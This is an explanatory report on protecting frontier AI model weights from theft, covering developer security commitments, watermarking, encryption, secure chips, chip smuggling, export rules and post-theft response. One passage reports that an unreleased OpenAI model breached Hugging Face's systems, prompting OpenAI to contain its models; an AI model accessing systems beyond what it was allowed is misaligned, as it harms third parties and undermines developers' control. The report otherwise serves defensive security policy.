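The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. When Anthropic introduced these protections in 2025, it aimed them mainly at criminals and less capable insiders. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, and employees with lasting access to systems that handle weights, as Williams would have been.

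Anthropic's policy recommends security close to SL4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or greatly speed up AI research, but doesn't commit the company to providing it. Anthropic argues that it can't promise this alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The company said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for faster AI research, based on what it expects from future models. By its own recommendation, developers at this stage probably need something like SL4.

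At that stage, Anthropic does promise to research unusually strong security and to keep central records of all critical development work. AI tools would search these records for signs of insider threats. Anthropic had begun two of the research projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and during development as well for "Critical" models. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework does not specify how to respond to a Critical model.

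That gap became important in August 2026. OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of one type of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes were meant to contain the models, but tighter network access should also hinder a thief.

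Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The framework did not show which level Google had reached.

Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so security matters mainly before release and for any models they keep private. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and other companies pledged to invest in protecting unreleased weights. The pledge set no security level and included no inspections.

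### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a company publishes what it promised, but they can learn very little about whether its defences work. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to disclosing where it has removed material. Its first report under the new policy is more than 100 pages long, but the section on notable security controls takes up no more than two. Keeping that section short is reasonable because a full description would help attackers.

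If the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Such reviews can find problems, as when the independent evaluator METR said in November 2026 that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But reading a report doesn't test whether the weights can be stolen, just as reading a missile inventory doesn't show what is in the containers. Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly yearly outside review, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

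Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator to review their risk reports, but even this review might not include an attempt to break in.

### Can a company keep out the most capable states?

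Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lockdown in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI companies treated security as an afterthought and that China could steal the results of their work. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, intense staff vetting and constant testing by the NSA. He thought only the government could provide this level of security.

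Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade, doubts that companies can keep weights from a highly capable state determined to get them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former senior adviser on preparing for advanced AI, argues that the weights are worth defending anyway.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a defence can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. According to RAND, even a top state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations. A developer at SL4 would force that state to use one of them, and would keep out criminals and most other governments. Even delaying a successful theft by six months might remove much of the thief's advantage.

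A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, objects to relying on SL4 once AI greatly accelerates research, because the most valuable models would be a state's top targets. The objection seems right for that stage. But SL4 looks better matched to the stakes for most models already on sale, whose lead over open-weight models will last only months.

The history of weapons security only partly supports Aschenbrenner's faith in government. Soviet nuclear troops kept their warheads secure, but the NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools. Government involvement can bring vetting powers and intelligence that companies lack, but it does not guarantee that staff follow the rules every day.

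Cost is the harder part of the dispute. A developer could limit lost revenue by protecting an unreleased research model at SL5 and keeping its commercial models at SL4, where customers can still use them. But it would have to keep its strongest model off the market for as long as that model needed SL5.

It would also have to start building years in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research.

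## Can stolen weights be traced, disabled or kept from running?

Developers cannot rely on any safeguard to keep out the most capable states, so they also need a plan for what to do after a theft. Governments have traced lost weapons by serial number, tried to build locks into them, and stored launchers apart from missiles. The equivalents for weights are hidden marks in the file, encryption, and controls on the chips a thief needs to run the model.

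### How a watermark identifies a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden serial number in the weights. The developer makes tiny changes to some of the weights in a secret pattern that is different for each copy. If a stolen copy turns up later, the pattern shows which one the thief took.

Brown and colleagues, who tested how far a thief could compress a model, also tested a watermark. It holds 128 bits, enough to record when the developer marked the copy and which data centre or server it was on. They spread these bits, plus error-correcting bits, over randomly chosen weights in one layer.

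Each marked weight changes by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of marked weights. With a million marked weights, each changes by 0.6 percent of σ. The developer knows the pattern, so it can still find the mark. The R changes add up to R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R, while the random variation in the weights adds up to about σ√R, so the mark is about six times as strong as the noise, however many weights carry it.

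Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. The researchers then retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens, which flipped fewer than 3 percent of the bits, and recovered the full message. (An error-correcting code of the kind they used can normally fix only about 1.4 percent, so the actual error rate was presumably lower than 3 percent.)

A real thief would probably do more damage to the mark. To repair their smaller compressed model, the same researchers retrained it on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Compression also rounds off the weights, which could erase such small changes. The test included neither compression nor any deliberate attempt to remove the mark. A thief with two copies that have different marks could compare them to see which weights the developer had changed.

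### What proof of origin can achieve

Proving that a model is stolen can help identify who leaked it, though it does not recover the model. Meta gave LLaMA to many approved researchers, and a different mark in each copy could have shown whose copy reached 4chan. Mistral's chief executive said the model that leaked in January 2024 had a watermark, which may be how the company traced it to a customer.

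If the mark identifies only a server and a time, investigators still need access logs to identify an employee. At Trenchant, Peter Williams had access to such logs. A developer should therefore keep the logs, and the list of which mark is in which copy, away from the people who handle the weights.

Proof could also support sanctions, like those the United States imposed in February 2026 on Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's exploits. But the watermark is in the file, not in the model's answers, so someone has to obtain the suspect weights to check for it. That may never be possible if a government runs the stolen model on a secret network. UN investigators had a similar problem when Chad would not let them examine missiles it had seized. Watermarks are most useful when a thief publishes or sells the weights.

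### Encrypting the weights

A developer can't switch off stolen weights remotely, because the thief controls the machine they run on. As with a missile, the lock has to be in place before the theft. For weights, that lock is encryption, which makes the file useless without a key.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and whenever they move between machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine could copy them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In a typical system it works as follows:

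1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The machine that will run the model sets up a sealed-off area in its processor. The hardware signs a statement of what software is running there, a step called attestation.
3. The key server checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is the approved version.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the sealed-off area, where even the machine's administrators can't read them.

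A thief who steals the drive gets only encrypted data. The main insider risk then comes from the people who approve the software and run the key server.

Intel, AMD, Amazon and Nvidia already sell the technology for confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it in their commercial services. It also describes a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and working systems. Most of this work protects models while they answer users, so it does less to protect snapshots saved during training. Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Its designers did not build it to withstand long attacks by the most capable states.

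### Chips built to protect weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, a secure weight module, which would be a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. The box would hold the weights in write-once memory with no path to the outside. It would run no general-purpose software and would erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

The complete module is probably several years from production. Companies in the field estimate that casings able to resist the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Even a perfect module would not stop a rival from training another model on the protected model's answers.

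*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses the tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights run correctly only on the matching chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon. Someone who stole such a chip would have one working copy, much like someone who stole a missile. However, the developer would need new chips for every new model, and a thief could still take the chips' design file.

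### Would these locks fail like missile locks?

Armies never widely adopted locks for shoulder-fired missiles, partly because a soldier may have only ten seconds to fire. Weights don't have that problem, since a server needs the key only when it loads the model. Decryption adds continuing overhead, however, because the chip reads the weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer.

*SeDA* (2025), a paper on secure chip design, explains that an encryption circuit handles only 128 bits at a time, so a fast chip needs many of them. A circuit that processes one 128-bit block per clock tick, at 1.5 billion ticks a second, handles 24 gigabytes a second. An Nvidia H200 reads its memory at up to 4.8 terabytes a second, so it would need 200 of these circuits to keep up. *Tessera* (2026) describes a way to decrypt weights at nearly full speed on the smaller chips used outside data centres,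 but so far it is only a reference design.

Keys are also easier to handle for model weights than for missiles, because servers can request them automatically. Deciding who should control the keys is harder, as it is with exported missiles. In current systems, the hardware vendor usually does. If the developer controls them, a military customer depends on the developer's continued cooperation. If the customer controls them, someone who captures its data centre may get the keys along with the weights.

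Weights have a clear advantage over missiles because customers want the protection. Companies with sensitive data ask for confidential computing to keep the AI provider from reading that data, so chip makers have a commercial reason to offer it. Data centres also replace their chips every few years, while armies keep missiles for decades.

| Protection | Status in 2026 | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
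| Encrypted storage and transfer | In general use | Weights on a running machine |
| Confidential computing | On sale; early use for AI services | Weights, if any of many components has a flaw |
| *Tessera*'s decryption method | Reference design | Models, to tampering that raises no alarm |
| Secure weight module | Proposed | The model's abilities, through its answers |

All of these protections fail if the developer leaves an unencrypted copy somewhere else, such as in an old backup.

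### How many chips does a thief need?

If the thief gets usable weights, the remaining obstacle is hardware. A two-terabyte model fits on two or three servers with eight H200 chips each, which is enough to serve a few users.

Serving a million people takes more hardware. Suppose each person receives ten pages of text a day, or about 6,700 tokens, and demand at busy times is twice the average. The service must then produce about 155,000 tokens a second at those times. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an eight-chip server produced about 14,800 tokens a second with a model of 671 billion weights. A thief with a bigger model and less practice might get 5,000 tokens a second from each server, and would need about 31 servers. Models that write long hidden reasoning before they answer could easily need ten times as many servers.

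| Use | Servers | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few users | 2 to 3 | 16 to 24 | 20 to 30 kilowatts |
| 1 million users, short answers | 31 | 250 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 1 million users, long reasoning | 310 | 2,500 | 3 megawatts |
| 10 million users, long reasoning | 3,100 | 25,000 | 31 megawatts |

These estimates could be several times too high or too low, but the range is wide enough to matter for policy because chip controls have little chance of stopping someone who needs 16 chips and a better chance of limiting someone who needs 25,000.

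### Chip smuggling

American rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the diversion "indisputable" but says nobody knows how large it is.

Single smuggling cases already involve far more hardware than a thief would need to run a stolen model. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Each B300 server has about two terabytes of fast memory, so two could comfortably run the model in the example, and 130 could run 65 copies.

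Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over an even larger amount of equipment. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up four American cases filed since November 2025. The California case may be one of them. At an assumed $400,000 per server, $974 million would buy about 2,400 servers. In each of the four cases, a front company bought the chips legally and a broker sent them on to China with paperwork that named a false buyer. Missile traffickers have used false end-user certificates in much the same way.

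Some buyers do not need to smuggle chips into China. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### Checking where chips are

CSET prefers to find diverted chips by measuring how long they take to answer a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a poor connection could also cause it, and a chip that never replies may be in China or just switched off.

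CSET concludes that such checks are affordable and would give investigators leads, which they would have to follow up with physical inspections. It recommends that an independent organisation run the system to avoid conflicts of interest.

For now, Nvidia is running its own location checks. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of AI chips Nvidia has sold.

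Congress may make checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. The semiconductor industry's trade group called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill.

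The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a tracking method on exported chips, and "periodic" inspections would count as a tracking method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies could move chips before an inspection they expected. Auditors of American missile stores recommended unannounced counts for similar reasons, which supports the objection. The bill also appears to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

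### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Location checks do not show who is using a chip over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to address this. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around export limits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

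"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800, so a data centre could rent out roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers, before it reached the limit. That is more than 30 times what a thief would need to run one copy of a stolen model. The threshold is better suited to limiting the training of new models or the serving of large numbers of people.

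The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that classification. Stealing weights is still a crime under trade secret law.

### A state thief may already have enough chips

Chinese companies already serve large numbers of users with models only months behind the best American ones. A Chinese intelligence agency could easily get three servers, or even 300, so chip controls can't stop it from using a stolen model to hack particular targets.

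The controls could still limit a government that wanted to use the model very widely, or to run thousands of copies on AI research, because that work would compete with the country's own companies for chips. Criminals need fewer chips and can rent them under false names. Cloud companies would have to catch them by checking customers' identities, but the November rule is not aimed at small customers outside the embargoed countries.

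### The first days after a theft

According to *AI Security Priorities*, companies have no established procedure for responding to model theft. Some standard responses, such as returning to an earlier version of the model, help if someone has tampered with it but do nothing about a copy elsewhere. The cases of stolen weapons and hacking tools suggest four early steps:

- **Stop the transfer.** Staff should cut outgoing connections from the affected systems, cancel passwords and replace keys. If the thief has only part of the file, this may prevent the loss.
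- **Protect the evidence.** The company should copy its logs to a place that staff can't alter and bring in outside investigators. Trenchant put Williams in charge of the inquiry into his own theft.
- **Check the other copies.** The same flaw or the same person may have given the thief access to other models and sites.
- **List what the model can do.** Defenders need to know which dangerous abilities the thief now has.

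Cutting the connections may also take a popular product offline. The company should decide in advance who can order that in the middle of the night, and practise making the decision.

### Who the company has to tell

The law does not always require a company to report a theft quickly. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. These rules now apply to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, but not to developers that remain private.

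California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty to report it under that provision.

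The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter, giving companies that have signed it five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which someone copies the weights. A developer would probably want to call the FBI sooner than any of these deadlines require, since investigators may know of similar thefts elsewhere.

### Warning the people at risk

When the NSA lost EternalBlue, it could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix. A developer that loses a model can't give such a precise warning, because the thief may use it to find flaws that nobody knows about yet. But the developer still has its own copy and can use it to search important software for the flaws a thief is likely to find. Anthropic's work with selected defenders on Mythos Preview is a precedent for this. If the stolen model could also help someone make a biological weapon, companies that make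 DNA to order could screen their customers more closely.

The developer needs an existing channel to reach everyone at risk. *AI Security Priorities* recommends an information-sharing centre for AI companies, like those that banks and hospitals use to warn one another about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, does some of this but does not include every developer. Companies may also withhold information because they fear lawsuits or competition law, so the proposal includes legal protection for those that report in good faith. The centre would need strong security, because attackers could use its records to find companies' weaknesses.

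A public warning could lead the thief to use the model sooner or publish it. The developer could reduce that risk by first telling software makers privately, so they could prepare fixes before the public warning. The software makers would then have to get the fixes to users quickly, since a model can turn published fixes into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.
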